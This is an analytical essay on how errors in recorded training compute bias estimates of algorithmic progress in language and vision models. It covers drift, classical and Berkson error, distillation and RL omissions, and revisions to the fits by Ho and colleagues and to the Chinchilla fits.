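Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If their pretraining compute was also similar, an estimate based only on pretraining compute would attribute the whole gain to algorithms. Some of the gain may be algorithmic, since Anthropic could have improved its methods as well as using more RL compute.

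### Teachers and synthetic data

Distillation and synthetic data also push estimates of algorithmic progress upward. Both often use a larger model to help train a smaller one, but the usual compute count covers only the smaller model. Epoch AI notes that the missing compute then appears as an efficiency gain.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. If a table records only that 3%, the compute needed for roughly the same performance seems to fall 33-fold. If it includes the teacher, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and there is no gain. Counting all of the teacher's compute is too strict when a developer would have trained the teacher anyway or uses it for many students. Still, a trend that mixes ordinary and distilled models partly reflects how common distillation has become.

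Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by running their two-step fit with and without distilled models. They got about 6× a year without them and about 5× with them, a small difference given their error bars. The difference is also in the opposite direction from the expected bias, perhaps because including distilled models added another family, Qwen 2.5, to the slope estimate.

The test is fairly weak because they could remove only the models they knew to be distilled. They suspect, for example, that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models probably used synthetic data, but don't know how much.

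Spending figures don't settle the question either. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest includes synthetic data generation, experiments and unreleased models, which the estimates don't separate. The estimates also cover only about a year at each company, so they don't show how the share changes over time, and any drift depends on that change.

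### Omissions that grow with compute

The share of compute that goes into RL may depend on a model's budget as well as its date. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) split fixed compute budgets between pretraining and RL for several small models. With a small budget, the best split put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because RL didn't work well on a weak starting model. The best share for RL increased as the budget grew.

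If commercial developers follow the same pattern, a table of pretraining compute understates the largest models most. Recorded log compute then rises by only 1 − *b* for each unit of true log compute, where *b* is the fraction of the increase that the table misses. The same gain in performance is spread over a shorter range of recorded compute, so the fitted slope is *k*/(1 − *b*), steeper than the true slope *k*. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is therefore (1 − *b*)*a*, lower than the true rate *a*.

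For example, suppose a model with 10²³ FLOP used no RL and one with 10²⁵ FLOP used half its compute for RL. The true difference is 2 orders of magnitude but the recorded difference is 1.7, so *b* is 0.15. True progress of 3× a year would then look like 2.5×. This partly offsets the upward bias from drift, although drift probably has the larger effect for models after 2024.

### Mixture-of-experts models

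Using total instead of active parameters would make DeepSeek-V3's recorded compute 18 times the correct value. Because mixture-of-experts models are mostly recent, such mistakes inflate recorded compute more for recent models than for older ones, which lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress. But if annotators make the mistake for only some models, they also add scatter, which raises the estimate.

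In an example with the earlier assumptions of 3× true progress, 4.1-fold compute growth and a spread *s* of one order of magnitude, the share of models whose compute is overestimated 18-fold rises steadily from zero to 20% over four years. The drift alone would lower the estimate of progress to 2.6× a year, but the errors also reduce λ to 0.88, which brings the combined estimate to 3.7×. One-sided errors in recent models can therefore bias the estimate in the opposite direction from the drift's own effect.

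### Closed models

For closed models, drift can arise when estimators tend to guess too high or too low in the same direction. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

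*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification by McCandlish that that figure includes RL. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" still allows larger totals for models such as Mythos and Fable.

If analysts overestimate compute more for recent closed models than for older models, *d* is positive and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. In the two-year example, doubling the compute figures for the second half of the sample lowered the estimate from 3× a year to 1.8×. However, Anthropic hasn't published compute figures for individual models, and its statement doesn't show whether outsiders also overestimate compute for other companies' models.

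A reasoning model's base model can be a guess. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* assumes in its comparison that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, but notes that GPT-4.1 is also quite possible. The same article has no compute estimates for Google's Gemini family. Missing models can also bias the trend. If closed models have the best algorithms and increasingly lack compute figures, the later years of the data will contain too many models with weaker algorithms, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too low.

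### When the record is a best guess

Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, reverses the classical model, in which the recorded value equals the true value plus an error. Under Berkson error, true log compute equals recorded log compute plus an error *u* that is independent of the recorded value and the date. A well-calibrated best guess has this property, because among all models recorded at 10²⁵ FLOP in a given year, the true values average 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale.

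Substituting this into the simple model gives

performance = constant + *k* × (recorded log compute + *u*) + *m* × date + noise

The term *ku* is unrelated to recorded compute or date, so it acts as extra noise. A joint regression still estimates *k* and *m* correctly on average, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is less precise but not attenuated. This holds exactly only for a linear fit. Fitting a curved scaling law can still produce some bias, because averaging a curved function over the errors gives a different result from evaluating it at the average error.

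In the earlier illustration, where λ was 0.73, a model whose noisy record was ten times the typical compute for its date had used 5.4 times the typical compute, on average. An analyst who understood how noisy the evidence was would enter 5.4 instead of 10. If analysts did this for every model, the entries would vary less than true compute does, and the fitted slope would be right.

Several steps in Epoch AI's methods tie a model's compute estimate to its date. When a paper doesn't name the chip, the annotator uses the average speed of that year's hardware. When developers don't report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of a similar period. Reviewers also question entries that look unusual for their year, which probably pulls some of them towards the typical value. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the geometric midpoint of its range, as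 expected of a best guess.

A guess in the middle of a range can still be consistently too high or too low. Five of the seven estimates in Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method were too high, and McCandlish's statement suggests that outsiders' figures for Claude are too high as well. A mistake in one year's average chip speed also affects every estimate for that year's models that relies on it, so the errors can drift over time.

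Errors in counts of operations look more like classical measurement error. An annotator who multiplies parameters by tokens and gets one of them wrong doesn't adjust the answer towards the typical model. Mistakes such as using a wrong peak speed or misapplying a formula also move the record away from the true value. When details are missing, the error may not average to zero. For example, assuming a single pass through the data can make the count too low but not too high.

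The entries are therefore probably a mixture, with mostly classical error in operation counts and a larger Berkson part in analysts' guesses. For a mixture, the reliability ratio is

$$\lambda = \frac{s^2 - \sigma_B^2}{s^2 - \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

where *s* is again the spread of true log compute among models of the same date, and σ<sub>B</sub> and σ<sub>C</sub> are the standard deviations of the Berkson and classical errors. With a true rate of 3× a year, *s* at one order of magnitude and errors at the level of Epoch AI's Likely label, a joint regression gives 7.6× if all the error is classical. If each kind contributes half of the error variance it gives 5.3×, and if all the error is Berkson it gives the correct 3×. So the biases calculated from the confidence labels are upper limits in this respect, and they are most likely to be exaggerated for the Speculative entries, which rely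 most on guesses.

Conversely, classical error in compute doesn't bias a regression with compute as the outcome, but Berkson error does, because the recorded values vary too little with performance. In the same illustration, with purely Berkson error and perfectly measured performance, this regression gives only 1.2× a year. A fixed-capability comparison that uses all the models reaching a given score has the same problem.

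Later disclosures could show which kind of error dominates. If it's classical, the entries that were highest for their date should mostly move down when developers publish the real figures, and the lowest should move up. If it's Berkson, the size and direction of the revisions should be unrelated to the original entries. Researchers would need copies of the table saved before the revisions.

### When the estimate comes from performance

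Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores requires assuming how efficiently its developer used compute. The estimate is the amount of compute the reference models would have needed to get the same scores.

In an illustration, the reference models score 60 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and gain 10 points for each order of magnitude. Two closed models both used 10²⁴ FLOP, but model X has algorithms three times as efficient as the reference models and model Y has algorithms a third as efficient:

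| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| True efficiency, relative to reference models | 3 | ⅓ |
| Score | 64.8 | 55.2 |
| Compute inferred from score (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| Efficiency according to the inferred figure | 1 | 1 |

The table therefore shows a ninefold difference in efficiency as a ninefold difference in compute. More scores would make the inferred figures more precise, but they wouldn't correct this error. In Epoch AI's test, the method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, as it would if that model were 4.6 times as efficient as the reference models, although noise in the scores could also have contributed. Anthropic believes that its training is more efficient than its competitors', and if that's right, the method would overestimate Claude's compute too.

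If analysts used one fixed reference curve for models from several years, inferred compute would grow at *a* + *g* instead of *g*. The drift *d* would then equal *a*, and a regression on those entries would find no algorithmic progress, however fast algorithms had improved. If analysts updated the reference models each year, the entries would reflect the progress of the reference models instead of the closed ones.

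Epoch AI's advice to exclude these entries is right for all three designs, but filtering by estimation method may not catch every case. The estimate for Inflection-2.5, for example, started from a developer's statement but was also influenced by benchmark results. Excluding these entries reduces circularity but makes the sample less representative, since most of the removed models are closed. Exclusion is still usually the better choice, because researchers can at least see which models are missing.

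### Directions and diagnostics

The effects below are for a joint regression unless the table states otherwise.

| Error in recorded compute | Effect on estimated algorithmic progress | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Same factor in every figure | None | Compare entries with developers' published totals; the ratio is the same in every year |
| Upward drift, as with overestimates of recent closed models | Too low | Make the same comparison by year; the ratio of recorded to published compute rises |
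| Downward drift, as with uncounted RL or teacher models | Too high | Refit with pretraining loss or base models only; the estimate falls |
| Omitted share that grows with compute | Too low | Among models of the same date, compare full and recorded totals; the gap widens with compute |
| Classical error | Too high | Refit with only the best-documented entries; the estimate falls |
| Berkson error | None in a linear fit; too low if compute is the outcome | Compare saved entries with later disclosures; revisions are unrelated to the old values |
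| Compute inferred from benchmark scores | Too low; zero if all entries use one fixed reference curve | Refit without these entries; the estimate rises |

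## How the language and vision estimates move when the counts change

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues have fitted their trend for language models to different inputs, which shows directly how much the trend depends on them. They tried other definitions of training data, and they corrected errors in their table between the March 2024 preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The median halving time ranges from 1.7 to 9.2 months, depending on the definition and the version.

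### What the language fit uses

Ho and colleagues collected test results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance as loss on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank.

The fit uses the parameter count N and the dataset size D instead of training compute, so errors in N and D affect it the way errors in compute affect other estimates. When a paper gave no parameter count, Ho and colleagues took it from another paper or an earlier model of the same design, or calculated it from the layer sizes. They excluded distilled models, which avoids the error of leaving out the compute used to train the teacher models.

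Leaving aside some rescaling, their preferred formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{y} t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{y} t}$$

where *t* is the date in years and A and B differ between the three test collections. The date coefficients α<sub>y</sub> and β<sub>y</sub> measure how fast each part of the loss shrinks when N and D stay the same. Dividing each by its exponent gives the yearly fall in the parameters or data needed, and the rate of algorithmic progress is the sum:

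$$a = \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_y}{\beta}$$

The halving time can be recalculated from the published coefficients:

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Date coefficient for parameters, α<sub>y</sub> | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| Parameter exponent, α | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Date coefficient for data, β<sub>y</sub> | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Yearly fall in parameters needed (log units) | 0.06 | −0.01 |
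| Yearly fall in data needed (log units) | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Rate *a* | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Halving time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Published median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

The small differences in the last two rows arise because the published figures are medians over bootstrap samples.

Almost all the measured progress comes from the data term. It contributes 94% of the rate in the preprint and slightly over 100% in the NeurIPS version, where the parameters needed for a given loss hardly change. This split is unreliable. In the preprint, the 95% intervals for both date coefficients include zero. When one coefficient is high in a bootstrap sample, the other tends to be low, so the total is estimated much more precisely than its parts. Ho and colleagues note that their model can't separate more effective use of data from improvements in the data itself.

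The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the data exponent, a small number in a denominator. The exponent's 95% interval in the preprint runs from 0.023 to 0.062. If the other three coefficients stay at their published values, moving the exponent across that interval changes the halving time from 5.1 to 13.0 months. That range covers most of the published interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

### Dataset size or tokens seen

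In the main fit, D is the number of tokens in the training dataset, however many times the model went through them. Early models often trained only on the text supplied with the test collection. Two models trained on the same text have the same D even if one made 10 passes and the other 100.

Ho and colleagues convert their result to compute with the rule C ≈ 6ND, in which D should be the number of tokens processed. But their 8.4 months is the halving time of parameters multiplied by *distinct* tokens, which is also the halving time of compute only if the typical number of passes over the data stayed the same. Suppose that number fell steadily from 50 to 1 between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given loss would then have fallen by 0.36 a year more, in log units, than the fit implies, and the halving time from the preprint's coefficients would be 6.3 months instead of 8.7.

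Ho and colleagues tested two other definitions. "Tokens seen" is the dataset size multiplied by the number of passes. The other gives repeated passes less weight, because a model learns less from text it has already seen, and the benefit drops considerably after about four passes. Around 90 models in the preprint had no recorded number of passes, and around 100 in the NeurIPS version. Ho and colleagues either dropped these models or assumed one pass. The table gives the median halving time in months, with the 95% interval in brackets:

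| Definition of D | Models with unknown passes | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Kept | 8.4 [4.5, 14.3] | 6.1 [2.6, 14.8] |
| Tokens seen | Dropped | 3.5 [1.4, 20.9] | 3.0 [0.9, 22.0] |
| Tokens seen | Kept, one pass assumed | 9.1 [4.8, 16.9] | 1.7 [−7.3, 20.2] |
| Tokens seen, repeats count less | Dropped | 5.7 [1.7, 28.0] | 3.4 [0.9, 10.9] |
| Tokens seen, repeats count less | Kept, one pass assumed | 9.2 [4.8, 18.1] | 5.8 [2.4, 16.4] |

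In the preprint, the halving time fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months when Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes and dropped about two-fifths of the models. When they changed the definition and kept every model, it rose slightly, to 9.1 months, so most of the fall came with the change of sample. In both versions, switching to the definition that discounts repeats moved the median by less than a month on its own, while dropping the models shortened it by 2.4 to 3.5 months.

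The result for plain tokens seen is different in the NeurIPS version. Changing the definition lowers the median from 6.1 to 1.7 months, and dropping the models raises it to 3.0. How much of the shift comes from the definition and how much from the sample therefore varies, even between two versions of the same table.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of the definition of D from the effect of the sample. The rows that assume one pass for models with unknown passes leave D unchanged for those models, so they mix the two definitions. Dropping those models both changes the sample and removes any errors from that assumption. Fitting plain dataset size to only the models with known passes would isolate the effect of the sample, but neither version reports such a fit.

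The coefficients are another reason to distrust the shortest halving times. In the preprint's fit to tokens seen, excluding the 90 models, the data needed for a given loss falls 23-fold a year while the parameters needed rise 1.7-fold a year. Neither rate plausibly describes the field. The two terms are probably offsetting each other, as they do in the main fit, but here the smaller data exponent (0.024) magnifies the result.

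The interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months includes negative halving times, which mean that compute requirements rose. No progress corresponds to an infinite halving time. The interval therefore includes infinitely fast progress, at a halving time of zero, but excludes the case of no progress, although Ho and colleagues rightly describe the result as no statistically significant improvement. Reporting intervals for the rate *a* would avoid this problem. The ends of all these intervals are also rough, because each end depends on the two or three most extreme of 100 bootstrap samples.

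In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues are more sceptical of tokens seen than in the preprint. Some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the training data, and counting the thousandth pass as fresh text makes D far too large as a measure of what the model could learn. They kept dataset size for simplicity but consider the discounted definition feasible too. The discounted definition seems better for predicting loss, but compute depends on plain tokens seen, so a fit could use the first in the scaling law and the second to convert the result into FLOP.

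### From "5 to 14 months" to "2 to 22 months"

The abstract of the preprint by Ho and colleagues gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract also gives 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so something other than the confidence level must have changed.

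The two intervals differ mainly because the preprint's came from the preferred formula alone, while the later one pools estimates from more than a dozen formulas. These formulas differ, for example, in whether algorithms improve the use of parameters, data or both. The preprint also had a pooled estimate of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6, but it wasn't in the abstract. The change between versions would have looked much smaller if the abstract had included it.

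Ho and colleagues also changed how they pool estimates. They previously combined the ten best-predicting pairs of a formula and a regularization strength (a setting that penalizes large coefficients), so the same formula could appear several times. The NeurIPS version includes each formula once, with its best setting, which better represents disagreement between formulas. The pooled median is 7.5 months. The results section gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as the 95% interval, but an appendix gives the same range as the 90% interval. The appendix is probably right, because another part of the paper gives a wider interval, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same median.

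The other change was to the data. Ho and colleagues reviewed the table a second time and fixed the errors they found, but they don't say which entries changed or by how much. The preferred formula's median fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, and its 95% interval widened from 4.5–14.3 to 2.4–14.8. Ho and colleagues point out that the new estimate is well within the old uncertainty range. But the abstract still says "8 months", even though the median changed substantially, from the equivalent of 2.7× a year to 3.9×.

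The difference compounds over long periods. Nine years of progress would cut the compute needed about 7,400-fold at a halving time of 8.4 months and about 210,000-fold at 6.1 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate from the pooled estimate and get a saving of about 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023. They warn that they don't observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data.

Most of the fall in the preferred estimate comes from the data exponent. Combining the NeurIPS coefficients with the preprint's exponent of 0.040 instead of 0.030 gives a halving time of 8.9 months, close to its original value.

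The review also shows that agreement between robustness checks can't reveal errors in the data they share. In the preprint, allowing for vocabulary size gave 8.0 months, adding an irreducible loss gave 8.8, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1, all close to the main estimate of 8.4. After the review, the same three checks gave 5.5, 5.4 and 4.5 months. Each had fallen by two to four months along with the main estimate.

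The halving time changed even in the simpler fixed-capability comparison. For models that match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, it fell from 14.9 months in the preprint to 11.7 in the NeurIPS version, although the range of losses was the same. A comparison with ALiBi instead gave 16.6 months. Both 11.7 and 16.6 months are well above the 6.1 months from the preferred formula.

In May 2026, the summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website still gave the older interval of 5 to 14 months.

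### Why the data exponent is so small

The data exponent of about 0.04 is far below the 0.37 from controlled experiments that Whitfill compares it with. That figure is a re-estimate from the training runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, who originally reported 0.28. The gap between 0.04 and 0.37 has at least four possible explanations, with very different consequences for the halving time.

The selection bias that Whitfill describes makes progress look too fast if developers with better algorithms use less data. They might use less because a company with much better algorithms can release the best model without collecting much data, while a competitor collects more to make up for weaker algorithms. Developers with better algorithms could also use more data, because companies that are good at building large datasets may be good at algorithms too.

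Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from the language table, with a true exponent of 0.37 and data efficiency that improved at 45% a year. The regression estimated 93% a year when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Whitfill had to assume how much algorithm quality varies between developers, and cautions that the results depend on this assumption.

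We might also expect a negative correlation in this table for a less strategic reason. Models trained on the text supplied with WikiText or Penn Treebank have much smaller datasets than models trained on general web text, but their data resembles the test more closely. Ho and colleagues give an example in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. But when they refitted their formula only to models that had trained on the supplied text, the data exponent rose only from 0.030 to 0.037. This gives little support to the idea, though the test is weak because some of those models also had other training data.

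Selection would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap. By Whitfill's formula, a developer with ten times as much data as another at the same date would need algorithms that use data about one-eighth as efficiently.

Random (classical) error in D could explain the whole gap only if λ were 0.11, which would mean errors almost three times as large as the real spread in dataset size. If datasets of the same date typically differ by a factor of ten, the typical error would have to be a factor of about 700. Some errors may be that large, since models with an unknown number of passes could have been trained for hundreds, but a typical error of that size isn't credible.

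The refits are also evidence against a large random error in D. If ignoring repeated passes had added such an error, correcting for them should have raised the exponent, but it fell. In the preprint, it fell from 0.040 to 0.024 when D counted tokens seen. In the NeurIPS version, it fell from 0.030 to 0.018, or to 0.026 when repeats count less. The change of sample confounds this comparison too, but all three refitted exponents are further from 0.37 than the originals.

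Whitfill's first-pass factor of nine comes from replacing 0.04 with 0.37 in the denominator. But selection and random error would also have inflated the date coefficient. Correcting that too gives a date coefficient of 0.036 − 0.33*g*, where *g* is the yearly growth of datasets in log units. The corrected coefficient reaches zero when datasets grow by 12% a year. Language datasets grew far faster, so the full correction would imply that algorithms became worse at using data. Since experiments show real gains, this type of bias can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, and the two exponents probably don't measure the same thing.

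The controlled experiments use a scaling law with an irreducible loss E, and their exponents describe only the part of the loss above E. Ho and colleagues set E to zero, so their exponents describe how the two terms that make up the whole loss shrink. The same fall in loss can therefore correspond to a large exponent in the controlled experiments and a small one in Ho and colleagues' model, because the part above E is smaller than the whole loss.

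The effect of this difference can be illustrated by asking how much the total loss falls when the data increases tenfold and the parameters stay the same. The last column uses the preprint's coefficients and assumes that the data term is a little under half the loss, as it is at the formula's reference point:

| Parameters | Tokens before the increase | Fall in loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula | Fall in loss, Ho and colleagues' fit |
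|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 23% | 4% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 11% | 4% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4% | 4% |

The gap is about sixfold for small models and disappears for a model of Chinchilla's size, so a good part of the ninefold difference in exponents comes from the formula.

Leaving out E should have little effect on the halving time, because it reduces the date coefficient and the data exponent by about the same proportion, and the rate is their ratio. But random error and selection reduce the exponent while raising the date coefficient.

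Ho and colleagues judged that leaving out E mattered little, because adding it hardly changed the fitted exponents. But the fitted value of E was about zero on WikiText-103, so they were comparing two nearly identical formulas. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 in their experiments. A better test would be to fix E at several plausible values and refit the other coefficients.

**A narrow range of compute.** Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the curves of Kaplan and colleagues (small exponents, no E) and of Hoffmann and colleagues (large exponents, substantial E) have similar slopes, so the table would contain little information about which is right. This is plausible and fits well with the difference in formulas, because the regression can describe the data without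 an irreducible loss by using small exponents.

Neither Ho and colleagues' formula nor Kaplan and colleagues' includes E, so comparing the two avoids that problem. Ho and colleagues write that their coefficients imply a loss proportional to about C<sup>−1/20</sup>, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.048. This seems too steep by a factor of two. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the exponent on compute is αβ/(α + β), which is 0.025 for the preprint's coefficients. So even between two formulas of the same type, the slope fitted to past models is only about half the slope from Kaplan's experiments.

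Random error would need a λ of about 0.5 to explain this smaller gap. As an illustration, we can treat N and D as a single compute variable and assume that compute doubled every six months, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite. If the fitted rate is 0.96, a λ of 0.9 would mean a true halving time of 11.5 months instead of 8.7, and a λ of 0.8 would mean 17 months. At a λ of 0.59, the true rate would be zero. A λ of 0.5 would again imply that algorithms got worse, so random error could account for only part of the gap unless compute in this sample grew much more slowly than assumed. Even so, fairly modest error could change the estimate a lot.

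Ho and colleagues tried a fit that uses compute as a single variable, and it behaved much as it would if compute were badly measured. The exponent on compute was just 0.004, and the halving time was 1 to 5 months. They reject this fit because it ignores the balance between parameters and data. The ratio of tokens to parameters in their table varies by more than five orders of magnitude, and a huge network trained on very little text wastes most of its compute. Even an exact FLOP count can therefore be a noisy measure of how much useful training a model had.

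### Deliberate errors in the Chinchilla data

The experimental exponents depend on counts too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts published for Hoffmann and colleagues' 50 model designs don't match their published dimensions. Applying a standard formula to the dimensions gives counts that differ from the published ones by 3.6% to 15.2%, and by 7.4% on average. A version of the formula that counts five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matches the published counts for 44 of the 50 designs.

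Refitting the scaling law with each of the three sets of counts didn't significantly change any of the five coefficients. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also stayed near 20. The models range from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, so errors of 15% should have little effect on the fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced much larger errors on purpose to see what would break the fit. They changed only the parameter counts and left the losses and token counts alone:

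| Deliberate error in N | Effect on the parameter exponent |
|---|---|
| Every count multiplied by the same factor | Almost none; the constant A absorbs the change |
| The same number added to or subtracted from every count, up to about 40 million | Ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Spread of the counts stretched or compressed on a log scale by a factor *s* | Proportional to 1/*s* |
| Independent random error in each count | Falls as the error grows, with much wider intervals |

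These results closely match the algebra for compute errors. When the typical random error reached a factor of about 24, the fit could hardly determine the exponent. The experiment is useful because it shows attenuation in a curved scaling law fitted to real training runs, where the straight-line formula is only approximate.

Changing the parameter counts by a constant is similar to including or excluding the embedding table. The largest change tested was extreme for the smallest model, which has only 42 million parameters.

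Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results are robust. That is mostly fair for the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, but estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the slope of the fit. If the data exponent is 0.37, raising the parameter exponent from 0.20 to 0.48 raises the exponent on compute from 0.13 to 0.21. A two-step fit that took its slope from these experiments would give halving times that differed by at least a factor of 1.6, even with the same time trend. A moderate error in how the smallest models are counted can therefore matter more than a large error that affects all models equally.

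### Image classifiers

The language study took its approach from earlier work on computer vision. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test, as a function of date, training compute and the number of training images. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy.

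Nearly all the measured progress here is in the use of compute. The improvement in the use of data is smaller and not statistically significant. Dividing the date coefficient for compute, 0.159, by the compute coefficient, 0.154, gives a rate of 1.03 a year and a halving time of 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40. Their figure is higher because it is the mean of the halving times across bootstrap samples, and a few samples with slow progress have very long halving times.

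The contrast with language, where nearly all the progress was in data, probably comes more from the tables than from differences between the two fields. More than half of the vision models trained on the same set of about 1.3 million images. With so little variation in dataset size, the regression provides little information about the effect of data, and Erdil and Besiroglu needed prior assumptions about the coefficients to keep the estimates from taking unrealistic values.

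Compute is a direct input to this fit, and most of the compute figures are estimates based on operation counts or chip-time. When Erdil and Besiroglu used chip-time and couldn't determine the utilization, they often assumed 30%.

If utilization improved over the period, this assumption would make the errors change over time. Suppose utilization rose steadily from 20% to 40% between 2012 and 2022, and every compute figure used the hardware method with 30%. Recorded compute would be 50% too high for the earliest models and 25% too low for the latest. A true halving time of 8.6 months would be estimated as 8.1. The effect is small because a factor of two spread over ten years adds little to the yearly rate. It would be even smaller in the real table, where many figures come from counting operations.

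This drift also matters for Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation of the gap between their nine months and the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown. They suggest that their method captures improvements in software libraries, which help chips run closer to peak speed, while Hernandez and Brown's retrained models all benefited from modern libraries. But a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations. It can appear as a saving in FLOP only through the hardware method, when a run finishes in fewer chip-hours and the annotator still assumes 30% of peak speed, in which case an error in the compute estimate would be counted as algorithmic progress.

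Faster software saves time and money, so it may deserve to count as another kind of progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares reductions in training time with reductions in FLOP across successive speed records for training NanoGPT, a small language model. It uses AI coding tools to estimate the token and FLOP counts. The two reductions track each other well, and improvements that don't reduce FLOP seem to play a relatively minor part.

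Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation for the gap, that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, is more convincing. They calculate a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%.

Random error in the vision compute figures probably matters less than this. For example, if the errors are Confident-level and compute doubles every six months, with a spread of one order of magnitude among models of the same date, the fitted 8.1 months would correspond to a true halving time of about 9.9 months. That is well inside the published interval of roughly 4 to 25 months.

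## How estimates based on benchmark scores depend on compute figures

Newer studies measure recent language models by their benchmark scores instead of their loss. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year, or halving times of about eight months to two months. Because most of these studies use Epoch AI's compute figures, much of the disagreement comes from how each study gets its compute slope and which models it selects.

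### A slope from three model families

To compare models tested on different benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted the curves to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting index, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit uses neither compute nor dates, so errors in compute figures can't affect the index itself.

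Compute enters in the two-step fit, where a model's capability is *k* times its log compute plus *b*, the quality of its algorithms and data. The table gives the results for each of the three Llama families and for two other fits to the same data, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Source of the slope | *k* | Yearly rise at fixed compute | Compute needed falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× a year [2, 10] |
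| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× [1, 10] |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× [7, 50] |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× [1.1, 6.5] |
| Joint regression | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× [7, 40] |

The two-step fit largely avoids attenuation because the compute of the Llama models is well documented. Errors in the other models' compute add scatter to *b* but don't bias its trend unless they drift over time.

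The disadvantage is that each slope comes from only four models. Suppose the four Llama 2 models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and the same amount of training text. If the capability of the largest were wrong by 0.1, which is less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the slope would be 0.16 or 0.24 instead of 0.20. The estimate of 4× a year would become about 7.5× or 2.3×.

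That calculation assumes that compute at the frontier grew 5.8× a year, a figure implied by the table. The yearly rise at fixed compute equals the total yearly rise minus *kg*, where *k* is the slope and *g* is the growth rate of compute in log units. From Llama 3.1 to Llama 2, the slope rises by 0.08 and the yearly rise at fixed compute falls by 0.14, so *g* must be about 1.75.

Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but couldn't explain why it is so low. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller models. Without that family, the average slope would be 0.19 and the estimate about 4.4× a year, so a single family with well-documented compute noticeably changes the estimate.

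### Other slopes from the same data

Estimating the slope from all models with a compute figure, regardless of date, gives 0.22. Ho, Denain and colleagues expect this to be too high because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so part of the fitted effect of compute comes from the algorithms. The size of the difference is plausible. If the true slope is 0.168 and capability at fixed compute rises by 0.297 a year, a fitted slope of 0.22 requires models with ten times the compute to be about five months newer on average.

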